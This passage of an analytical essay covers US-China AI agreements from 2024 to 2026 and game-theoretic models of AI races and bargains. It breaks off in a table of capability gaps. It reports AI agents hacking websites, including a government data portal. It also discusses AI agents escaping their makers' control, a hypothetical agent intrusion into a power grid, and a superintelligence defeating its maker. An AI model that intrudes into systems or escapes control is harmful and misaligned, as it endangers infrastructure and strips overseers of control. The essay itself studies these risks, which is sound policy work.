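# Deals between governments to manage powerful AI, compared with acting alone and with treaties

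## What a deal on AI is, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

At the end of a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue between officials on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and to open a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the three-sentence passage in which the White House announced this. The passage does not limit what either country may build or require either to disclose anything.

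This is a deal, though a thin one. A deal is an exchange of commitments between governments in which each side's part depends on the other's, whatever legal form they choose. An incident channel qualifies because American officials have no reason to staff a line to Beijing that nobody there answers. The agreement is thin because neither government gave up anything it wanted to keep. In a more substantial deal, each side would give up something it valued in return for the other's restraint. For example, the United States might cap the computing power that its companies put into a single AI system, on condition that China does the same and lets somebody check.

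The case for a deal starts with dangers that neither government can prevent alone. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gave several examples, including attacks on infrastructure, help with building biological weapons, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks online by themselves) that escape their makers' control. The last had already happened. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

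### Frontier AI, and why so few firms and factories matter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from billions or more numerical settings. Developers arrive at these settings through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text, images and practice tasks, and adjust the settings a little at a time until the results improve. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and operating a web browser. The skills that make it useful are also worrying, because a model that helps programmers find and fix faults in their code can help attackers find the same faults.

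Training and running such models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the calculation done on them. A leading developer runs tens of thousands of these chips or more for months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Few companies can pay for this, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. Even fewer companies supply the chips. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

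This narrowness is why people think a deal between two governments could achieve much. Washington and Beijing have legal authority over almost every company at the frontier. Chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects, so officials can count them, trace them and block their sale. The United States already blocks sales of the most advanced chips to China. Its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

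The advantage fades over time, though. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy or a developer can publish, and running it takes far less compute than making it did. A deal that covers the few firms at the frontier this year does little about the many that will reach the same level later.

"Superintelligence" ordinarily means AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, which many researchers fear and some companies are trying to build. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. The Korea Times reported that Trump prefers the term because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. So when an American official speaks of "SI incidents", the official could mean incidents caused by an ordinary chatbot.

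### Three routes and five questions

A government worried about a rival's AI can act alone, strike a deal, or work for a treaty. Acting alone means adopting a policy without any commitment from others. The government might race to get ahead, obstruct the rival (as export controls on chips do), or hold back its own companies and hope that others follow. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties in international law, though in the United States the word usually means an agreement that needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

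Deals and treaties overlap. Two governments can write a deal into a treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with several of their arms agreements, or make it as a political commitment, which is not binding in international law. The September agreement looks like a political commitment, since its public record is a fact sheet and a foreign ministry statement. The practical contrast is between a bargain among a few governments, whatever its legal form, and a binding text that many states join.

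These routes can be compared by how fast each can start, whom it covers, whether compliance can be checked, how long it lasts and what the parties must give up. The September agreement does much better on some of these than on others. It was quick to reach, with officials discussing AI in the days before the summit and the leaders announcing the result at the end. It covers only the United States and China, which have most of the frontier AI, and leaves out Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines used to produce them.

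The arrangement has no way for either side to verify that the other is keeping its word, and it is hard to see how verification would work. If the line stays silent, Beijing cannot tell whether the Americans had no incidents or had one and kept quiet. Its survival also depends largely on Trump and Xi, which is a weakness. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in November, "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The arrangement requires almost nothing of either side, which probably explains most of its other features.

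### From Geneva to Washington, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first met for a dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, to follow up an understanding President Joe Biden and Xi had reached in San Francisco the year before. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gave the Chinese foreign ministry's account. The American chairs were Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the National Security Council. Their counterpart was Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, who was joined by officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Each delegation described its view of the risks and what it was doing about them at home. China argued that the United Nations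 should be the main channel for governing AI and protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

The two sides held no second round while Biden was president, and the protest is probably the best clue to why. China's main complaint was the limits on chip sales, which it saw as a large part of the subject. The limits were settled American policy, and the Americans had no intention of negotiating over them. They wanted to talk about technical risk and China's own misuse of AI. With that disagreement, even a meeting that both foreign ministries called "constructive" could leave officials with nothing to do next.

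In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, a limit on use that their officials' talks in Geneva had not produced. Biden's White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, mentioned it two years later. The limit was easy to accept. As far as anyone outside knows, neither military was planning to hand the launch decision to software, and the leaders announced no way for either side to check the other.

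Under Trump, the talks took place alongside talks on trade. He went to Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to visit China since 2017, and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opened with the visit's expected benefits for businesses and consumers. The two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and arranged for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn. They also set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, two standing bodies to manage commerce between the two countries.

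The AI talks developed alongside these arrangements. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published on 21 September, described that month's exchanges on AI as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group, Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the consultations, where the two teams agreed on a channel for major AI emergencies. Both men are much more senior than the people who met in Geneva, and they also negotiate over tariffs.

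The presidents came to the Washington summit with different ideas of what the talks were for. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quoted Trump as writing beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Xi, speaking at the White House, said the two countries had both the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, which is compatible with Trump's statement only if "control" means very little.

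The trade terms from the same summit are more specific than the AI terms. The White House said that the two sides had reached consensus on more favourable tariffs for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, and that China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028. The summit also produced a new working group on access to farm markets, and efforts to restore supplies of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, were to continue. The year's summits also extended a truce in the tariff dispute to 10 January 2027. Most of these terms include a number or a date, and customs officials can check the coal shipments, whereas the AI terms set a deadline for the next talks. No published condition links the AI terms to the trade terms, so China could, on paper, let the coal contracts lapse and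 keep the incident channel, or drop the channel and keep the contracts.

### What the two September texts leave open

The White House set out the AI terms in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry issued its own statement, which The Straits Times quoted alongside the fact sheet. The two match in substance. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents, and both put the next exchange in or before November. The match has some value because the two governments often give accounts of a meeting that hardly overlap.

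The two governments use different names for the new forum. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term super intelligence, and it called the forum the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese statement calls it the China-US AI Dialogue and refers to the incidents as AI incidents. The difference is harmless by itself, but it suggests that it would take a lot of work to agree on a definition that mattered, such as which models a limit applies to.

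Neither text describes how the channel works. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, pointed out that the White House had given no start date, and that nobody had clarified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, also raised the question of what counts as an incident with the news agency AFP, guessing that it might be a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. He also asked who would be at each end of the channel.

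These gaps matter most in the situation the channel seems designed for. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by *The Straits Times*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had got into other people's websites. He thought it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, and he called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

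Suppose an American company's AI agents have entered the control systems of a Chinese power grid. The company's engineers may well be the first to know, so there needs to be a rule on how soon they must tell Washington. Officials there then have to decide whether the event counts as one they must report to Beijing. A successful intrusion surely does. A failed attempt might not, even though the Chinese operators may have noticed it and be waiting for a call.

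A government would also say "This was an accident" after a deliberate attack, so to be believed, the Americans would have to send evidence, such as records of what the agents did and proof that the company had shut them down. Those records would also show Chinese analysts how capable the model is and where its safeguards failed, so an American official would hesitate to send them, as would a Chinese official in the opposite position. Even without evidence, a hotline may still be worth having for its speed, as the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 was. But how much it can calm either side depends on what the two governments have agreed beforehand about evidence, and they have not publicly agreed on anything.

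### Shenzhen, November 2026

For some weeks after the summit it was unclear whether the dialogue had begun. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent authorities", as 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reported. The United Daily News report counted the September talks between Bessent and He as the first round, which fits the White House's phrase "the next exchange". The Chinese ministry did describe the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

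Bessent gave the fullest official account of the talks' purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Under his plan, as described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but added that Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

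The exchange on testing is the only new item in that list, and it is a sensible choice for governments that do not trust each other. An American laboratory can explain how it checks whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen, and it does not have to share the model or even the test results. But some of the best tests are sensitive, because people could learn what is dangerous from a good list of dangerous questions.

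Six days after the speech, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, but Trump and Xi still met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to a Chinese state-media account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always stays under human control.

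Bessent described a more definite result, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". If it holds, this agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement was in no written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz observed that the Chinese ministry's account referred to human control in general, with no specific limit on military systems. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had still explained how the understanding would work.

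Bessent's sentence uses two phrases with different scopes, "any military decisions" and "major military actions." Only the first would cover a drone's choice of a single target. Centrum.cz asked whether it is enough for a commander to approve an operation as a whole, or whether someone must confirm each strike. A human could also be "involved" without deciding anything, if commanders come to rely on AI recommendations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and that wartime pressure could lead commanders to this kind of reliance unless the limits are clear.

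Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). He had also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety. Yet VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. No text of the guardrails accompanied these remarks, so it is hard to know whether he meant more than the military understanding.

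Whether the November round took place depends on which meeting is meant. The Korea Times had taken the White House's deadline to refer to the leaders' own meeting, which did happen and touched on AI. The United Daily News reported that a separate session of the officials' dialogue was set for 27 November, with preparations under way in the trade channel. It is unconfirmed whether the officials met that day or settled anything. The firmest outcome of the month is therefore Bessent's spoken account of the military understanding. Xi's published words are consistent with that account but do not confirm it.

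Analysts expected only small steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told AFP before the meeting that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought the talks were possible partly because Trump felt confident that the United States was ahead. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the governments might prefer to begin with farm trade, which he considered relatively easy and a much better place than AI and chips to show results and build trust.

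The smallest step that would make a difference on AI itself is probably an administrative one. The two governments could define an incident, name a contact office on each side, and agree how soon one must call the other after an incident and what the call must cover. This would not restrict anyone's research, but unlike the September agreement, it would commit each side to something specific enough to tell whether it had broken its promise.

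## Why a bargain can leave both governments better off

The September agreement required so little of Washington and Beijing that neither needed much reason to sign it. They would need a stronger reason to sign a deal that limited what they could build. The usual argument is that a race between them endangers both countries. Companies that expect a rival to overtake them test their systems less and release them sooner. If one of those systems escapes control, or helps somebody start an epidemic, people in both countries suffer, whichever country built it. Two governments that agree to go more slowly make this less likely, and the reduced danger is a gain they can divide between them.

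Each government will compare the terms on offer with its fallback, which is what it expects to get without a deal. The terms that both prefer to their fallbacks form the bargaining range. This range can exist even if the governments dislike or distrust each other, although distrust may stop them from agreeing to terms within it.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate anything. Suppose that winning the race to the most powerful AI is worth 100 to a government, that coming second is worth 20, and that a catastrophe leaves both with 0. One state, the leader, has the more capable AI and wins 70% of the races that end safely. Racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The fallbacks are then:

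- Leader: 0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20) = 60.8
- Trailing state: 0.8 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20) = 35.2

Now suppose a deal would cut the risk to 5%, and the two governments agree in advance how to divide the 120 that a safe outcome is worth to them together. The deal is then worth 114 on average, compared with 96 for the two fallbacks combined. The whole gain of 18 comes from the lower risk, because a safe outcome is worth 120 with or without the deal.

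| | Leader | Trailing state |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback (a race with a 20% risk) | 60.8 | 35.2 |
| Smallest acceptable share of the 120 | 64 | about 37 |
| Value of an even split after the 5% risk | 57 | 57 |

The smallest acceptable shares are a little higher than the fallbacks because even under the deal there is a 5% chance of getting nothing. They total about 101, which leaves 19 to bargain over. An even split would give the trailing state far more than it expects from a race, but the leader would refuse because it could expect only 57 from the split and 60.8 from racing. The leader's fallback is 76 multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so an even split becomes acceptable to it only if racing carries more than a 25% risk of catastrophe. A leader's willingness to accept equal terms therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

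Whether a deal is worthwhile also depends on how much it would reduce the danger. If both governments thought a catastrophe was 20% likely with or without a deal, the leader would want 76 and the trailing state 44, which uses up the entire 120. A government can therefore be very frightened of AI and still see no point in a deal if it thinks the deal would barely reduce the danger.

The example also assumes that the two governments agree on who is likely to win. If each thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would want 64, and together they would want more than the 120 available. With this kind of overconfidence, a deal is possible only if neither puts its own chances above about 64%. The example further assumes that the two sides can divide the 120 however they like, but in practice a government can hand over only certain things.

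### Two games and what they imply for policy

Two governments can both gain from a deal and still be tempted to cheat on it. The strength of the temptation depends on which of two games they are playing. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

The prisoner's dilemma, with illustrative numbers:

| | China holds back | China races |
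|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this example, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, when each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The other game is the stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each could leave to catch a hare alone. It is also called a trust dilemma. The payoffs below come from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, an argument against racing to superintelligence:

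| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back in this game, the United States does best by holding back too. It races only if it fears that China will. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither government can do better by changing course alone.

The two games require different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, because an American president who was certain that China would hold back would still want to race. A deal has to change the payoffs, for instance by making it likely that cheating will be detected and punished. In a stag hunt, the governments mainly have to convince each other that they will hold back, and inspections or sharing their plans might be enough even without penalties.

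How confident each government must be that the other will hold back depends on the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that China will. That threshold seems too low. If racing alone were worth 9 and a mutual race 5, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the United States would need to be 83% sure that China would hold back.

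People disagree about which game the governments are in, mostly because they disagree about what happens to a state that races alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ranked mutual restraint above racing alone because they thought a race was very risky even for the winner. That ranking makes the game a stag hunt. But a state whose rival has stopped is under less pressure to hurry, so it could build more safely and still get the benefits of winning. A government that sees things this way would rank racing alone above mutual restraint, which puts it in a prisoner's dilemma.

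The level of danger can also determine which outcomes are stable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with the safety research. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. In this middle range, a leading firm that slows down gains if its rival then slows too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. In one of the paper's examples, this leaves the leader slightly worse off than if it had raced from the start, with a payoff of 0.340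 instead of 0.345.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with the research has to give up less growth. This suggests that governments could improve the prospects of a deal by funding safety research before reaching one. The model is about firms that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

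### When information makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner that chose 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

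A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds one instead, the team's payoff is 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the precautions that serve it best, given what it expects the others to choose.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1, and let the maximum capability be 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these risks of disaster:

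| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability has an even chance of winning. Cutting precautions would raise that chance a little, but it would also add risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, so in this case it takes full precautions. A team that knows it is weak would win less often anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting precautions, and it does cut them. When both teams' capabilities are public, close races are the dangerous ones. The second team can catch up by taking fewer precautions, so the first has to cut its own to stay ahead. If the two are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions at all.

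However, when enmity between teams is low and cutting corners helps a lot, full public information can be safer than private information, though complete ignorance is still safest. In the model, lower enmity always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does.

This result may not count against a deal, even though governments would have to learn about each other's AI to check that each was keeping its word. The teams in the model choose their precautions once and can never respond to one another, whereas a government that sees its rival speed up can speed up too. A rival that expects this response has less reason to speed up.

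Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond in this way, but secrecy makes it harder. If progress stays hidden for a while before a model's release, a firm that stops holding back can build a longer lead before anyone notices. When the risk is in a middle range, firms keep holding back only if this delay is short enough. So information about each other's progress seems to help governments that have agreed to hold back as long as the other does, but harm governments that are racing. One risk is that a deal reveals the two sides are nearly level and then collapses, leaving them in the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous.

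### Trading restraint for technology

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) asked whether a leading state could share technology with a trailing state in exchange for its staying out of a race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not using it to make weapons.

The model has two states and many rounds. In each round, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. At some point that neither can predict, a discovery will produce "transformative AI" and end the contest. The state that gets there first receives a large reward, and the other suffers a loss.

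Under the deal, the trailing state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the trailing state an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery. If either state breaks the deal, both act as they would have without it, which usually means racing. If both keep the deal, the leader is certain to win, and the trailing state gains technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

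Whether a deal works often depends on how far one state trails the other. A trailing state that is close behind would rather try to win, while a leader that is far ahead faces too little threat to make concessions worthwhile. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one case they computed, the deal works only if the trailing state is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race.

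It appears when everyday advances in AI are valuable enough that a trailing state would keep researching however far behind it fell. If they are worth less, a large gap is enough to avoid a race, since a state far enough behind will drop out or accept a deal. If they are worth too much, both states race regardless of the gap.

Higher stakes can make this deal easier. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same case, the deal stopped working at every gap between the two states. The trailing state became willing to concede, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

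Sharing technology can also sustain a deal when cash payments cannot. A leader that paid its rival in cash would pull further ahead each year, until the rival was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. Expecting this, the rival would start racing before that point, and the leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, so the deal collapses. A single large payment does no better, because the rival can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the gap steady, so the rival can always threaten to return to the race. In some cases in the model, however, only cash works.

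The bargain's weak point is that the trailing state must accept that the leader will certainly reach transformative AI first, in return for older technology in the meantime. China might accept this if it expected second place to be uncomfortable but bearable. It would be much harder to accept if Chinese leaders believed, as many American advocates of racing do, that the winner could dictate terms to everyone else.

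### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Those advocates usually argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps even the power to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, so the United States must not let China get it first. Katzke and Futerman accept the premise about military advantage for the sake of argument, and also assume that states are rational and well informed, and want above all to survive. They argue that if all this is true, the race is too dangerous to enter.

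The first danger is war. If China thought an American project was about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, it would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war small. If Chinese spies could steal the model, China would not need to attack, but the United States would lose the lead it had been racing for.

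Katzke and Futerman considered several ways out of this dilemma and found none convincing. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. The project might stay secret, but its energy use and construction would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

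The next danger is losing control of the system. A system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat its maker's army. Such a large advantage would also probably require AI to improve extremely quickly, since rivals would otherwise catch up. That would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

Katzke and Futerman also see a danger within the United States if it wins the race. The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, so the United States could lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

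I find the argument strongest against people who believe in a decisive advantage and treat the race as safe.

The argument is weaker against people who want a general lead in technology for ordinary economic and military reasons. Katzke and Futerman described this as the dominant view in American politics when they wrote.

The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that states want above all to survive. A state that cares only about survival has no reason to build superintelligence once its rival has stopped. But a state that also wants to dominate might accept some risk of disaster for the chance to do so, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma.

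Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is still rational. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers a Chinese victory no better than a catastrophe. Building is then the safer choice. A deal changes this only if it lowers the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%. The example therefore supports restraint that each side can check, but gives neither side a reason to stop alone.

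### Making a deal before anyone knows who will win

Two governments can both gain from a deal even when they have no shared catastrophe to avoid. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares an early deal to insurance. A homeowner can insure a house before lightning strikes it but not afterwards. Similarly, two powers can both gain by promising to share before they know which of them will end up more powerful.

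In the essay's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each government values any tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth only as much to each government as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would guarantee it 5,000.

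The gain shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict. Forethought measures it as what is left of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to make it give up the gamble:

| Chance that the favourite wins | Units left to divide |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as each had between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. The deal is much more robust than the one in the worked example, where a 70% favourite refused equal terms. Both sides could accept it even if each thought it was 90% likely to win.

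This argument depends on how much governments dislike gambling. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth just over 5,000 units to each, and an even split would gain them nothing. Leaders seem to fear ruin more than they desire total control, but that is only weak support for the particular scale that Forethought uses. A leader who thinks only victory counts would see little value in a guaranteed half.

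Forethought argues that both powers should prefer to make a deal early, because new information will on average make the outcome more predictable and the gain from a deal smaller. The side that is ahead has a reason to hold out, since waiting may strengthen its position, but in theory the other side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

The most serious objection, which Forethought acknowledges, is that a deal would be hard to enforce. Once one side can take everything, it has little reason to honour a promise to share. A shorter deal would be less of a commitment, but both sides might then race to be stronger when it came up for renewal.

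Governments also risk making permanent decisions before they understand what they are giving away. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit and including clauses that cancel a deal if it turns out to have been badly conceived. Owen Cotton-Barratt went further in a response to Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum summary of the essay. He proposed that the parties could agree only on general principles and leave wiser successors to work out the terms.

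Other commenters questioned whether dividing resources was the right aim. One, OscarD, worried that two separate camps might threaten or fight each other, and preferred that the two countries build a single AI together that would give weight to both. Michael Dickens thought that governments willing to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely. His objection is strong, because a promise to share the winnings does not by itself make the race safer. It would do so only if governments with less to lose from coming second also became less willing to cut corners.

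### Do governments believe the danger is large?

All of these arguments except Forethought's depend on at least one government believing that racing is dangerous and that a deal would reduce the danger. In the worked example, one worried government is enough. Suppose the leader thinks a race carries only a 5% risk, the same as the deal, while the trailing state still thinks the risk of a race is 20%. The leader then wants at least 76 and the trailing state at least about 37, which leaves 7 to divide. If only the leader is worried, 12 is left to divide, and if neither government is worried, nothing is left.

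*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must seem before states would pause. In its model, a state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible. The paper sets the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm of a catastrophe against it.

If two evenly matched states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and expect the winner to take everything, the formulas give two thresholds for the harm from a catastrophe. Both states race if the harm is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. Between those thresholds, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same. If the loser could expect to keep 30% of the benefit, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is ahead, there is also a range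 in which the leader pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the higher thresholds. They point to open letters from researchers and to polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is shown to be safe and controllable. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain that year, and the safety institutes several governments then set up.

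This is weak evidence about what the two governments believe. Letters and polls show what researchers and the public think. The declaration and the institutes showed official concern, but they required very little of governments, and a state that saw only a small risk might have supported them too. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The preprint also contains almost nothing about what Chinese leaders think, and two of its contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

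China's government may not see itself as part of the race that the models describe. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington so far appears to be promoting a race to superintelligence. If so, China might give up little by promising not to build a superintelligence it was not pursuing. But it might also see little danger in the present competition, and so have little reason to make concessions to end it.

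The year's diplomacy fits a modest level of concern better than a high one. Both presidents have spoken of keeping AI under human control, and both governments wanted a channel for incidents. Neither has publicly offered to slow its own companies if the other does the same, which a government near the upper thresholds would probably try. But a worried government might also keep quiet because it feared looking weak or saw no way to check the other side's compliance. An offer to accept a burdensome limit if the other side did too would be much stronger evidence of what either government believes than another statement about risk.

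## Why the United States would hesitate, whether ahead or behind

A government can believe that a race is dangerous and still turn down a deal, because the terms it will accept depend on its chances of winning. In the worked example, a state with a 70% chance of winning refused an even split. The United States leads China in frontier AI, but only by months, and China leads in several industries that AI needs or is likely to change. So American officials have to consider a deal knowing that the United States is ahead but may be overtaken.

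### Who is ahead, and in what

Researchers usually measure the American lead by how many months ago an American model scored as well as the best Chinese model does now. The result depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate Epoch index of hacking skills to place GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested hacking skills, and NDTV reported its results. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* based its estimate on dozens of tests.

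Some of these estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models openly and the leading American ones mostly do not, so these estimates also roughly compare the two countries.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
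| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 months on average |
| NDTV, on the British institute | Chinese open-weight and closed models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 months |

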